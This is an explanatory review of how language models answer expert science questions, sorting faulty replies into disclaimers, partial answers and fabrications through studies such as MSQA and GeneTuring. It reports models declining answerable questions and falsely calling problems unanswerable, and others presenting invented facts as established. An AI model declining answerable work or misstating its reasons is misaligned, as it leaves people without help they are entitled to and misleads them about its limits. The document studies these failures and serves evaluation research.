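# Admitted ignorance, partial answers and fabrication in language models' answers to expert science questions

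## Three ways an answer can fall short

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text, its training text, and uses them to reply to what a person types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Scientists ask them about specialist work, and the replies can fall short in three ways. A reply may contain a *disclaimer*, a statement that the model lacks the knowledge or the means to answer. It may be a *partial answer*, which is correct but omits a sub-question, condition or detail that a complete answer needs. Or it may contain a *fabrication*, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Most researchers call fabrication "hallucination".

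One answer can have more than one of these faults. Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported all three among the wrong answers they read for *MSQA*, a set of 1,757 graduate-level questions in materials science. Researchers in other fields have listed rather different faults.

### What makes a question expert-level

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a trivia question: which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? The answer, Oasis, is one word and needs no qualification.

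One question in MSQA is how the structure of clumps of tetraphenylethylene carboxylate, a fluorescent compound, changes as ice squeezes the liquid around them into smaller and smaller pockets. The answer has several parts, each of which applies only to a stated range of pocket widths. In pockets wider than 2 micrometres, the clumps are loosely packed and their arrangement keeps changing as the space narrows. At 2 micrometres the arrangement settles. Below 0.5 micrometres a second change begins, and the clumps compress into a denser form. Someone who replies that the clumps get denser as the pockets shrink has the right general idea but leaves out one of the two transitions and both of the sizes at which things change.

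Expert questions also tend to concern things that few people have written about. Each MSQA question, for example, comes from a single research article. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how thin coverage affects recall by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real and relevant, and used the number of published works on a topic as a proxy for its coverage in the training text, which they could not see. In 37 of the 38 models, references tended to be better on topics with more published works. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

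Performance improves slowly as models get larger. Smith and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that it would take a model about thirty times larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro to raise the rural dropout score to 0.90. References are an unusual kind of fact, so the same curve may not hold for melting points or gene functions. But the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same general pattern and adds that failures on rare topics are often fabrications.

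### One question, four answers

Here is an invented example, simple enough for anyone to judge: "At what temperature does water boil, and at what pressure?"

| Kind of answer | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "I don't have reliable information about the boiling point of water." |
| Partial answer | "100 °C." |
| Fabrication | "Water boils at 85 °C at normal sea-level pressure." |
| Complete answer | "About 100 °C at one atmosphere, which is roughly the air pressure at sea level. At lower pressure it boils at a lower temperature." |

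A reader who has no way to check the answer loses time on a disclaimer and learns nothing about the question. But they also form no false belief, and they know to look elsewhere.

The fabrication leaves the reader with a wrong number and no reason to doubt it. Anyone with a kettle and a thermometer could soon discover this error. A wrong number about an obscure alloy could go unnoticed much longer, because anyone who knew enough to spot it would not have needed to ask. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) makes a similar point about flawed reasoning, which students tend to miss because detecting it takes expertise.

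Whether a partial answer misleads depends on the reader's situation. The answer that water boils at 100 °C is adequate at sea level, but at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, so a cook there who times a recipe for 100 °C will get the timing wrong.

It therefore matters whether a faulty answer is incorrect, incomplete or both. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes all four combinations of correctness and completeness. For the invented question, "100 °C" is correct at the pressure most people have in mind, but incomplete because it omits that pressure. "100 °C at half an atmosphere" is complete but incorrect, because the temperature and pressure don't match. "Water always boils at 85 °C" is both incorrect and incomplete. The paper separates the two faults partly because their remedies differ. A wrong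 figure needs checking against a source, whereas a missing one may need only a more specific prompt.

A reply can also be entirely true without answering the question. For example, "When water boils it absorbs heat and turns to vapour" gives neither a temperature nor a pressure. It answers no part of the question, so it is not really a partial answer, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues put such replies in a separate category.

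### When a disclaimer is warranted

*Abstention* means giving no answer, whether in free text or by choosing an "I don't know" option. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as refusal to answer and treats it as a matter of degree. One of the survey's examples of partial abstention begins "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be". A disclaimer is therefore not quite the same as an abstention, because a model can give a disclaimer and still answer.

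A disclaimer is *warranted* if the model could not have answered correctly and *unwarranted* if it could. The disclaimer about boiling water is unwarranted, since any current model can answer that question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test, calls the two possible mistakes "false abstention" (declining to answer when one of the options is correct) and "false commitment" (picking an option when none is correct).

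Unwarranted abstention is easy to provoke. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it about 34.5% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell by 19.8 percentage points. The researchers then reran the problems on which the models had abstained, without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

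If a model either solves a problem or guesses at random between two answers, 66% means that it solved about a third of these problems, so most of the abstentions may have been justified. The problems were also pure logic, and the three models were small, fast ones; in a separate comparison, Ling and colleagues found that larger models were less prone to the effect. The models' explanations for abstaining are more troubling. When asked, they said in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem was unanswerable, which it never was. The reason a model gives for a disclaimer is therefore poor evidence of whether the disclaimer is warranted.

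Some unwarranted disclaimers have causes outside the model. Many systems use *retrieval*, in which software finds passages in documents or databases and gives them to the model along with the question. Martin-Boyle and colleagues built such a system and asked it about a paper devoted to explaining the design of a microphone array. The reply was that the context did not explicitly state the type of microphone architecture. Such a reply can do worse than waste time, because a reader who had not seen the paper might well conclude that the information did not exist.

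Whether a model "could have answered" also depends on the conditions under which it was asked. Calderon and colleagues tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of late 2025, could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the original passage leading up to the missing words. But they failed on 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer plain questions without reasoning first. The test was strict, since a model had to get four versions of each question right, two of them asked backwards. Across the models tested, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly available. So the same disclaimer can be warranted when a model must answer at once and unwarranted when it has time to reason, and anyone judging it has to specify which conditions applied.

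### Why a partial answer is hard to notice

A partial answer is harder to recognize than a refusal, because nothing marks the omission and the sentences around it can be accurate and well written. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe a reply about how engineers had tested some microphones before use. It correctly listed four kinds of measurement but omitted the frequency and sound pressure at which the engineers had calibrated sensitivity, as well as the equipment and surroundings for other tests. The experts thought that the bare list would mislead anyone who relied on it, and that such an omission could do as much harm as a large one by "appearing to be sufficiently informative".

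People are bad at noticing how much information they are missing. *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,261 adults read about a school with a failing water supply and recommended whether it should merge with another. One group read seven points covering both sides. The others read only four of these, a neutral point and the three that favoured one side. They rated their information just as adequate as the full group did and felt just as competent to decide. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendation, at 0.71 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

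A dispute over a school is quite different from a question about microphones, and the participants had no relevant expertise, but another result bears on partial answers. When some of the participants went on to read the missing points, their recommendations as a group came close to those of people who had seen everything from the start. They were able to use the information but had not noticed that it was missing.

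Software has the same trouble, in a more extreme form. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that check AI-written medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes, one clean and one with a single fault, and measured how often the checking model gave the faulty note the lower score, where chance is 0.5. Across eight checker designs, the rate was 0.79–0.94 when something had been added or altered and 0.50–0.63 when something had been left out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap outside medicine. On lists whose full contents were known, a model reviewer beat chance by 0.28 at catching wrong entries and by only 0.04 at finding missing ones.

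This may not be true of expert readers, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as errors. The model did better when Fox and colleagues had it list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. Even then, the better of their two methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

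### What a score records

Most tests of question answering supply a list of that sort in advance. A *reference answer* is the answer that graders treat as correct. A *model grader* is a language model that scores another model's answers, usually against a reference answer. The reference gives the grader something definite to look for, so the figures from medical notes probably overstate the problem here. The problem remains, though, because someone must still decide how much a missing item matters. In MSQA the grader could label an answer "correct", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". "Mostly correct" allowed for missing minor details, and Cheung and colleagues counted it as correct. Under that rule, "100 °C" passes if the grader treats the pressure as a minor detail. The MSQA grader matched human judgement in 77.38% of cases.

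*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so abstentions count as failures. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, and on the other 40 one model abstains while the other fabricates. Both have an accuracy of 60%, although only the second gave 40 false answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) makes this objection to ordinary tests, and how scoring affects guessing has become a separate research topic.

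*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them will be correct. Şenol and colleagues measure calibration only on answers that the model gave without hedging, because their other scores already count abstentions. They label every response as an abstention, a hedge, confident and correct, or confident and wrong. These labels distinguish the two imaginary models, but there is no label for an answer that is correct but incomplete.

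Researchers read wrong answers even when they already have an accuracy score, because the score does not show whether the model lacked a fact, the model failed to recall it, or the retrieval software failed to find the right page. Someone who knows the field can often tell what went wrong, and can see which omission makes an answer useless. Researchers use these readings to build an *error taxonomy*, a set of named and defined categories for sorting faulty answers. The work is slow, and readers do not always agree on the boundaries between categories.

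## Materials science: the three failure patterns found in MSQA

Many tests of materials knowledge require a number or a letter as the answer. *MatSciBench* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains 1,340 college-level problems, most of them numerical. Cheung and colleagues asked for explanations instead in MSQA, published in May 2025. When a model has to explain, it can admit that it doesn't know, answer only part of the question, or make something up.

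The main purpose of MSQA was to compare models' scores. The paper lists the three failure patterns in one paragraph near the end, and how far the list can be relied on depends on where the questions came from and how Cheung and colleagues graded the answers.

### Questions written by models

Cheung and colleagues began with 3,000 materials science papers published between 2000 and 2021. They gave a language model each paper's abstract and had it summarize the paper's purpose and propose research questions. The model then received a detailed section of the same paper, picked the most specific question, reworded it so someone could answer it without the paper, and wrote an answer. A further step merged several candidate answers into one. A keyword filter removed questions containing words such as "this", "study" or "the sample", which tend to refer to a text the person answering would not have.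 The result was 1,757 questions with long reference answers and another 1,757 in true/false format.

Two doctoral students checked 50 of the question-and-answer pairs. They judged whether each question was clear, specific, relevant to the field and factually correct, and whether each answer addressed the question, was accurate, followed a clear logic and included the key details. Cheung and colleagues report that 92.86% of the pairs met all the criteria. That percentage can't come from 50 pairs, since 46 is 92% and 47 is 94%, so they probably left some pairs out of the calculation (39 out of 42 would fit).

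If the same rate holds throughout, about 125 of the 1,757 pairs have some fault. The instructions for the model grader nevertheless describe the reference answers as "expert-validated". Each reference answer also comes from one section of one article, so a reply based on a different study, with a different sample or temperature, could be correct but not match it. More checking would not remove this problem.

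### An example of each pattern

The paper's appendix has one example of each pattern. Cheung and colleagues print the question and the model's reply, but not the reference answer or the model's name.

In the example of a disclaimer, the question is how destroying a small cluster of manganese, calcium and oxygen atoms affects the flexibility of part of a protein called CP43. The cluster is where photosystem II, the group of proteins that plants use to split water, does the splitting. The reply opens with a statement that the model is not aware of any information about the effect on CP43. It then explains what the cluster does, lists some things that can destroy it, and repeats that the model cannot give any details.

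More than half of this reply is background that anyone asking such a question would already know. It makes no claim about the flexibility of CP43, so it can't mislead anyone on that point. Checking whether the disclaimer was warranted would require asking the same model again, perhaps with more time to reason, but the appendix reports no second attempt.

The partial answer is about methylammonium lead iodide, a semiconducting crystal used in experimental solar cells. A semiconductor is "intrinsic" if its electrical behaviour comes from the material itself and not from impurities. Real crystals always have some impurities and defects, which usually affect how the crystal conducts. The question is how this crystal's band structure, the range of energies its electrons can have, influences its intrinsic behaviour despite the defects and impurities.

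The reply gives the size of the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in the crystal cannot have. It names the atomic orbitals at the edges of the gap and explains why the crystal absorbs visible light so well, but it never mentions defects or impurities. A complete answer would need to identify the energy levels the defects create, because levels deep inside the gap trap charge and do much more harm than levels near its edges. The reply would be a decent answer to the question of why this crystal makes a good solar cell. A newcomer could learn several true things from it without noticing that it leaves the original question unanswered.

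The fabrication is in a reply about polysarcosine, a water-soluble polymer that chemists join to other polymers in blocks. The question is how the length of the polysarcosine block affects how much protein sticks to the material. According to the reply, short blocks (about 4–10 units) let more protein stick and long blocks (about 20–50 units) keep it off. Cheung and colleagues mark the claim about short blocks as false. The reply also gives poly(L-lysine) and poly(ethylene oxide) as examples of water-repelling polymers, although both dissolve in water and poly(ethylene oxide) is a standard material for keeping proteins off surfaces.

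The claim about short blocks is wrong but plausible. Longer water-loving chains often do protect a surface better, and a chemist reasoning from general principles might have guessed the same. But the reply presents this guess as an established fact about these particular polymers. Without the reference answer, a reader of the appendix can't see what the original study found instead.

### Partial answers that passed

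OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers. It was supposed to label an answer "correct" only if it contained every essential concept in the reference answer, and "incorrect" if it had major errors or lacked core concepts. A "mostly correct" answer could contain slight inaccuracies and lack minor details. The published accuracy counts "mostly correct" answers as correct. The table lists them separately, and its last column counts only answers labelled "correct".

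| Model | Correct | Mostly correct | Incorrect | Published accuracy | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 363 | 885 | 223 | 84.84% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 254 | 888 | 329 | 77.63% | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136 | 840 | 495 | 66.35% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 3 | 37 | 1,026 | 694 | 60.50% | 2.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41 | 860 | 856 | 51.28% | 2.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 15 | 800 | 942 | 46.39% | 0.9% |
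| Qwen-2.5-7B with retrieval | 504 | 1,033 | 220 | 87.48% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama 3 with retrieval | 362 | 1,144 | 251 | 85.71% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B with retrieval | 330 | 1,167 | 260 | 85.20% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4-mini with retrieval | 207 | 694 | 856 | 51.28% | 11.8% |

The top three were leading commercial models in early 2025. The others are small models with at most 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. All are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the scores are mainly useful for what they show about the grading.

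Grok-3 has the highest combined score of any model working without retrieval, but only about a quarter of its answers were fully correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave six "mostly correct" answers for every "correct" one. The DeepSeek model's combined score is nine percentage points higher than Qwen-2.5-7B's, yet it gave slightly fewer fully correct answers.

Some "mostly correct" answers may have been complete but slightly inaccurate, so they shouldn't all be counted as partial answers. Partial answers also occur among the "incorrect" ones. The reply about lead iodide could have received either grade, depending on whether the grader regarded the defects as a minor detail or a core concept. The counts therefore show that many incomplete answers may have passed, but they don't give the number.

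The counts for each of the three commercial models add up to 1,471, 286 short of the full set. Their percentages use this smaller total, while those of the open models use all 1,757 questions. If all the missing questions were failures, Grok-3's accuracy would fall from 84.84% to 71.0% and Claude's from 66.35% to 55.5%.

The true/false questions also give a reason to doubt the high scores. Grok-3 got only 65.05% right when it answered directly. A model that knew 84.84% of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 92%. Knowing about 30% and guessing the rest would give about 65%, and 30% is much closer to Grok-3's share of fully correct long answers. The true/false statements may depend on finer details than the long answers do, or some may be marked with the wrong answer. But the most likely explanation is that "mostly correct" was a lenient grade. Gemini and Claude also did worse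 on the true/false questions than their long-answer scores would suggest.

McGrath, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, used a finer scale for long answers about materials. Their grader, GPT-5.1, gave each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so an incomplete answer could earn partial credit. On questions about basic theory, the best of the small open models they tested, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 0.600. This scale is fairer to partial answers than a pass mark, but a model could average 0.6 either by getting most of every answer right or by answering 60% of the questions perfectly and scoring zero on the rest.

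### Retrieval, specialist training and reasoning

Retrieval greatly improved the results of most of the small models. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 41 fully correct answers to 504, more than Grok-3 gave without retrieval. Such large gains make sense because each question came from a single article. If the software finds that article, the model only has to read and summarize it.

Retrieval raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 46.39% to 51.28%. Cheung and colleagues call the improvement marginal and suggest that the model had too little training on long passages and retrieved text. But its fully correct answers rose from 15 to 207, so retrieval seems to have completed many answers that were already good enough to pass. The 51.28% should be treated with some caution because it is also Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy without retrieval, with 856 incorrect answers in both cases. The match could be a coincidence or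 a copying error.

Cheung and colleagues expected better answers from three models with specialist scientific training. HoneyBee, trained on materials science, gave no fully correct long answers and 343 mostly correct ones. Mol-Instructions gave four acceptable answers out of 1,757. LlaSMol gave 85, and often replied with chemical names inside formatting tags left over from its training. With retrieval, HoneyBee's accuracy fell from 19.53% to 2.73%.

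On the true/false questions, the best of the three models scored 28.34%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so ignorance of materials science cannot explain the result. Cheung and colleagues think that narrow training had damaged the models' ability to reply "True" or "False". A reply in the wrong format counts as a failure but isn't a disclaimer, a partial answer or a fabrication, so the three patterns do not cover every failure. Mol-Instructions and LlaSMol were trained for work with molecules, so calling all three models specialists in materials science is questionable.

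Specialist training has since worked much better. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the newest MSQA results in *FrontierMat*, using only the true/false questions. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, scored 65.2% before they trained it further on materials papers and 73.8% afterwards. A fifth of the training text was general material, such as encyclopaedia articles and computer code. In trials, smaller models' general abilities had deteriorated without it, which fits Cheung and colleagues' explanation of the earlier failures.

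The same Qwen model scored 94.8% on MaScQA, a set of questions from an Indian graduate engineering entrance exam. Such a large gap between two tests of the same subject is odd. MSQA's questions cover the results of individual studies, which are harder to know than textbook material, but errors in its model-written reference answers may also lower scores.

Asking models to reason step by step lowered the true/false scores of all the open and specialist models. The DeepSeek model's score fell only slightly, from 52.74% to 51.91%. Cheung and colleagues found that the models introduced false statements in the intermediate steps and then relied on them. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts, but it can only recover facts a model has stored, and these small models probably lacked many of the facts they needed. The commercial models had mixed results. Grok-3 rose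 from 65.05% to 71.37% and Claude rose slightly, while Gemini fell from 72.85% to 71.54%.

### How reliable the grader was

GPT-4o's overall agreement with human annotators was 77.38%. It was most consistent on answers labelled "correct", so the disagreements were concentrated among the "mostly correct" and "incorrect" answers, the labels on either side of the pass mark. About three-quarters of Grok-3's answers received one of those two labels, so its accuracy depends heavily on the distinction GPT-4o made least reliably.

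GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, was a far worse grader than GPT-4o. When Cheung and colleagues switched to it, the measured accuracy of Phi-4-mini rose from 46.39% to 92.26% and that of the DeepSeek model from 60.50% to 96.07%, although the answers had not improved. GPT-4o-mini favoured long replies and accepted vague ones. When a question asked how a particular hydrogen bond affects the shape and stability of a small molecule, GPT-4o-mini passed a reply that only explained hydrogen bonding in general. It also passed a reply that described the compound Li₄SnS₄ as an anode material, when the compound is a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries ions between the electrodes.

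Short answers are much easier to grade. In *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science*, Bajan and Lambard (2025) used GPT-4o to mark replies to 644 MaScQA questions, nearly all of which have a letter or a number as the answer. When they checked its marks by hand, it was right 95.5% of the time with a one-sentence instruction and 97.9% with detailed steps. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 94.6% with the detailed steps. Part of the difference from MSQA comes from the number of labels, since two graders have fewer ways to disagree when they choose between "correct" and "incorrect" than when they have three options.

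Marking only the letter of the chosen option is reliable, but it can pass answers that contain false statements. One exam question asked what happens to the electrical behaviour of mercury as it cools to 3 kelvin. The correct option was C, that it changes from a conductor to a superconductor. The model Llama2-7b chose C but wrote that mercury becomes an insulator, which is the opposite of a superconductor. GPT-4o marked the reply as wrong, but Bajan and Lambard overruled it because they counted only the letter. They corrected 48 of GPT-4o's marks for Llama2-7b, mostly from fail to pass.

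### How common each pattern is

Cheung and colleagues say they read the wrong answers manually and in detail, and they call the three patterns recurrent. They don't say how many answers they read, who read them, which models wrote them or how often each pattern appeared. The appendix adds only the three examples, so readers can't tell how many of Claude's 495 incorrect answers were disclaimers.

Cheung and colleagues had most of what they needed to produce such a count. When the two doctoral students found fault with a reference answer, they had to tick a reason on a form: an irrelevant response, factual errors, unclear logic, missing key details, or "other". Factual errors and missing key details correspond roughly to fabrications and partial answers. The form had no box for a disclaimer, presumably because a reference answer would rarely contain one. Cheung and colleagues report no results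 from applying such a form to the models' wrong answers.

An earlier, smaller study gives a rough idea of the proportions. For *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (2024), Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues wrote 70 questions about atomic layer deposition, which grows very thin films by exposing a surface to one gas after another. GPT-4o answered them, and seven of the researchers, all experts in the technique, scored its answers from 1 to 5. They could choose which answers to review and produced 236 reviews.

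The experts criticized answers for vagueness more often than for inaccuracy. The answers averaged 3.9 for accuracy and 3.6 for specificity. Answers to 18 of the 70 questions received at least one below-average score for accuracy, compared with 29 for specificity. On a closer reading, the experts identified at least five suspected hallucinations. Answers to more specific questions tended to be less accurate.

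Vague answers are often also incomplete, because they leave out the numbers and conditions that an expert wants. A later review, *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), summarizes the experts' findings as hallucinations, implausible recommendations and replies that sounded reasonable but were too vague, and does not list disclaimers. Yanguas-Gil also notes that relying on human experts limits the size of such studies, which is why researchers turn to model graders.

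FrontierMat tests much newer models than MSQA does, though its questions are multiple-choice. Chen and colleagues based its 330 problems on real experiments. In 232 of them, more than one statement is correct, and the model has to select every correct one. It gets half a mark if it omits a correct statement and nothing if it includes any wrong one. Unlike MSQA's pass mark, this rule penalizes omissions less than errors.

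The best general-purpose model, GPT-6-Astra, scored 53.7% overall. On the problems with several correct statements, 83% of the general-purpose models' wrong answers included at least one statement that the study did not support. Almost half contained all the correct statements plus at least one unsupported one. Claude Opus 5.5 chose about three statements per problem, though the average problem had 2.33 correct ones. GPT-6-Astra more often left out correct statements, which it did on 30% of the problems. On 19%, it chose all the correct ones and added something unsupported.

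Choosing a plausible but wrong option is a milder fault than writing a false sentence unprompted, especially since many of the problems require the model to predict a result it hasn't seen. But the mistake resembles the one about polysarcosine, where the reply gave the outcome expected from general principles instead of the one the researchers had observed.

GPT-6-Astra also produced something close to a disclaimer. One problem was about the strength of a third version of a graphene-reinforced copper alloy, given the strengths of two others. The model calculated how much the third version's smaller grains should add to its strength. It then declined to go further, on the grounds that "none of the proposed numerical comparisons is established". Chen and colleagues agree that grain size alone does not determine the alloy's strength. The model was right that the evidence did not prove any of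 the comparisons, but the task was to predict what the experiment would show.

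## Genomics: GeneTuring and its separate score for admitting incapacity

Cheung and colleagues found disclaimers among wrong answers about materials but did not count them. In genomics, the study of an organism's complete DNA, researchers counted disclaimers by hand and scored them separately in models' answers to GeneTuring, a set of short questions about genes and DNA sequences.

Anyone could look up the answers to most GeneTuring questions in a public database. In one task, the model must name the chromosome a gene is on. In another, it is given a gene's identifier in Ensembl, a genome database, and must provide the gene's official symbol. For instance, ENSG00000169194 is the identifier for IL13. A gene symbol can't be partly right, so a model that doesn't know one can only say so or get it wrong.

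### From 600 questions to 1,600

Hou and Ji (2023), in *GeneTuring tests GPT models in genomics*, put 600 questions to six models and scored 10,800 answers by hand, an average of three per question from each model. New Bing, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, performed best overall and hallucinated much less than the others. Hou and Ji credited its ability to recognize questions it could not answer, which they called "incapacity awareness". They argued that improving this ability matters as much as improving accuracy.

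But New Bing also got far more answers right. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reprints the scores for nine of the twelve tasks. New Bing averaged 0.44 out of 1, against 0.16 for GPT-3 and 0.12 for ChatGPT. On gene name conversion, the task with Ensembl identifiers, it scored 0.85 and the other five models scored 0. Web search probably explains much of its lead.

In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) expanded the test to 16 tasks with 100 questions each. They tested ten set-ups, collected three answers to each question from every set-up, and judged all 48,000 answers by hand. Three set-ups use OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone, with web access, or as part of SeqSnap, a tool the researchers built to query genetic databases. Two are versions of GeneGPT, the earlier database tool from Jin and colleagues. The other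 five are GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Advanced and two small models trained on biomedical papers, BioGPT and BioMedLM. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

### How an answer gets its score

The graders first decided whether the model had understood the question. If it had, they checked whether it admitted that it couldn't answer. If it gave a definite answer instead, they scored that answer from 0 to 1.

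Shang and colleagues define incapacity awareness as the share of understood questions that the model admitted it couldn't answer, and hallucination as the share for which its answer scored 0.

Each task has its own rule for scoring answers from 0 to 1. An answer naming a chromosome is either right or wrong, while an answer listing the genes linked to a disease is scored by the share of the known genes it mentions. For the overall score, Shang and colleagues changed every 0 to −1 to penalize hallucination, but counted disclaimers and misunderstood questions as 0.

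Here is an invented example, for a disease with four known genes:

| Invented reply | Score for correctness | Contribution to overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Names all four genes | 1 | 1 |
| Names one of the four | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Names one of the four and nine unrelated genes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Names nine unrelated genes | 0 | −1 |
| Says it doesn't know which genes are involved | None | 0 |
| Misunderstands the question | None | 0 |

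A model that gave each of these replies once would average 0.08. Without the penalty it would average 0.25.

Two of the replies name the same number of unrelated genes, but only one counts as a hallucination. The other also names one correct gene, which raises its score above 0, although a laboratory that followed up all ten genes would still waste most of its effort. Under this rule, a partly correct answer never counts as a hallucination, however much of it the model made up.

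The rule is much harsher on tasks with all-or-nothing marking. In one, the model has to translate a gene's DNA into the amino acid chain it encodes, and the chain must match the reference exactly. A single wrong letter in a chain of several hundred counts as a hallucination, and the model loses a full point. Comparing hallucination rates between tasks is therefore risky.

On all-or-nothing tasks, the overall score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. On yes/no questions, guessing at random averages 0, the same as always giving a disclaimer.

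The graders did not check whether disclaimers were warranted, so a model that could have answered gets the same 0 as one that couldn't. The repeated answers would allow a rough check, because a disclaimer on one attempt looks unwarranted if the same model answers correctly on the other two. Shang and colleagues have published all the answers but don't report this comparison.

### Where the models disclaimed and where they guessed

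Disclaimers were especially common on the two DNA alignment tasks. Alignment means finding where a stretch of DNA comes from. The model is given 100–150 letters of DNA and has to name the human chromosome they come from in one task and the species in the other. Gemini Advanced replied to one species question: "Unfortunately, determining the exact organism from this short DNA sequence alone is not possible."

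Disclaimers were rare on gene name conversion. GPT-4o got 99% of these questions wrong without web access and 99% right with it. Web access also greatly reduced its errors in finding a gene's official symbol from an alternative name and in naming the chromosome a gene is on.

It made almost no difference to questions about single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are places in the genome where people's DNA differs by one letter. Databases label each SNP with a code such as rs983419152, and the questions ask which chromosome the SNP is on or which gene it is associated with.

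Shang and colleagues suggest that gene names are common on the web, whereas many SNPs are rare variants with little or no public documentation. That can't be the whole explanation, because they took the questions and answers from the public website of the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the American agency that runs many of the main genetic databases. Jin and colleagues explain it better by pointing out that search engines usually don't index the records inside specialist databases. The same problem affects alignment, since a search engine is unlikely to find a page containing 150 arbitrary letters of DNA.

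### What database tools changed

GeneGPT avoids this problem by letting the model query NCBI's databases directly. Its prompt includes worked examples of web addresses that request particular records. When the model writes such an address followed by an arrow, the software pauses the model, fetches the record and adds it to the text. The model then continues writing. For a DNA sequence, the request goes to BLAST, a program that searches a database for the most similar sequences.

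In the 2023 tests, the full version of GeneGPT scored 1.00 on both SNP tasks, while New Bing scored 0.00 and 0.01. In the 2025 tests, GeneGPT reached 91% on human DNA alignment and 84% on the species task. SeqSnap, the only other set-up that could align DNA, did slightly better, with 92% and 85%, and had the highest overall score.

However, SeqSnap scored 0 on gene name conversion, according to *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026). This is probably because SeqSnap sorts questions into types before choosing a database request, and Shang and colleagues describe requests for alignment, SNPs and DNA sequences, but none for gene names. GPT-4o was probably answering those questions from memory, as it did without SeqSnap, and it guessed just as readily.

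A database query can also fail to return the answer. Jin and colleagues sorted GeneGPT's errors by cause, and this accounted for all 17 of its errors on gene location. A disclaimer would have been appropriate each time, but the error categories don't show whether GeneGPT gave one.

Abdelsalam and colleagues ran six models, some of them newer than those in the 2025 study, on the 1,600 questions. The best model without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 253 correctly, or about 16%. With GeneGenie, a system that gives models access to databases and BLAST, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1,158 correctly, or about 72%.

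These figures probably understate what the models knew, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. A model could be marked wrong for giving a species' Latin name or for adding words to a correct answer. On a yes/no task asking whether a given gene codes for a protein, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3% with all the tools, although random guessing would score about 50%. Abdelsalam and colleagues blame ambiguous database records and inadequate prompts, but the answer format may also be at fault. When Jin and colleagues marked this task in the 2023 version, they had to convert "yes" and "no" into "TRUE" and "NA" to match the answer key.

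Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 1,347 questions without tools, and the published scores don't show how often it admitted that it didn't know.

### Do the models know their limits?

Shang and colleagues argue that incapacity awareness is crucial for dealing with hallucination. They point out that models hallucinated less on the alignment tasks, where they gave more disclaimers. This pattern follows partly from the scoring. When a model understands a question, it either gives a disclaimer, scores 0 (a hallucination) or scores above 0. Without a database tool, the models hardly ever scored above 0 on alignment, so each additional disclaimer meant one fewer hallucination.

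Their practical argument, that a wrong gene can lead a laboratory to spend months testing the wrong target, is stronger. But that is a reason to want models that can detect when they are likely to be wrong, and the results give little sign that these models could. If GPT-4o could, it would have given disclaimers on gene name conversion, which it got wrong 99% of the time, and on SNP location, which it got wrong almost every time.

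A simpler explanation is that models give disclaimers when a question looks impossible. They would give one when asked to align 150 letters of raw DNA, which looks like a job for a computer program, but would answer when asked to convert an identifier, which looks like a memory test where any gene symbol is a plausible reply.

Gemini's disclaimer about the species fits this explanation. Gemini was right not to answer, because it could not search for the sequence, but it gave the wrong reason. A hundred or so letters are usually enough to identify the species, and SeqSnap and GeneGPT did so in about 85% of cases. The models that Ling and colleagues tested made the same mistake about logic problems.

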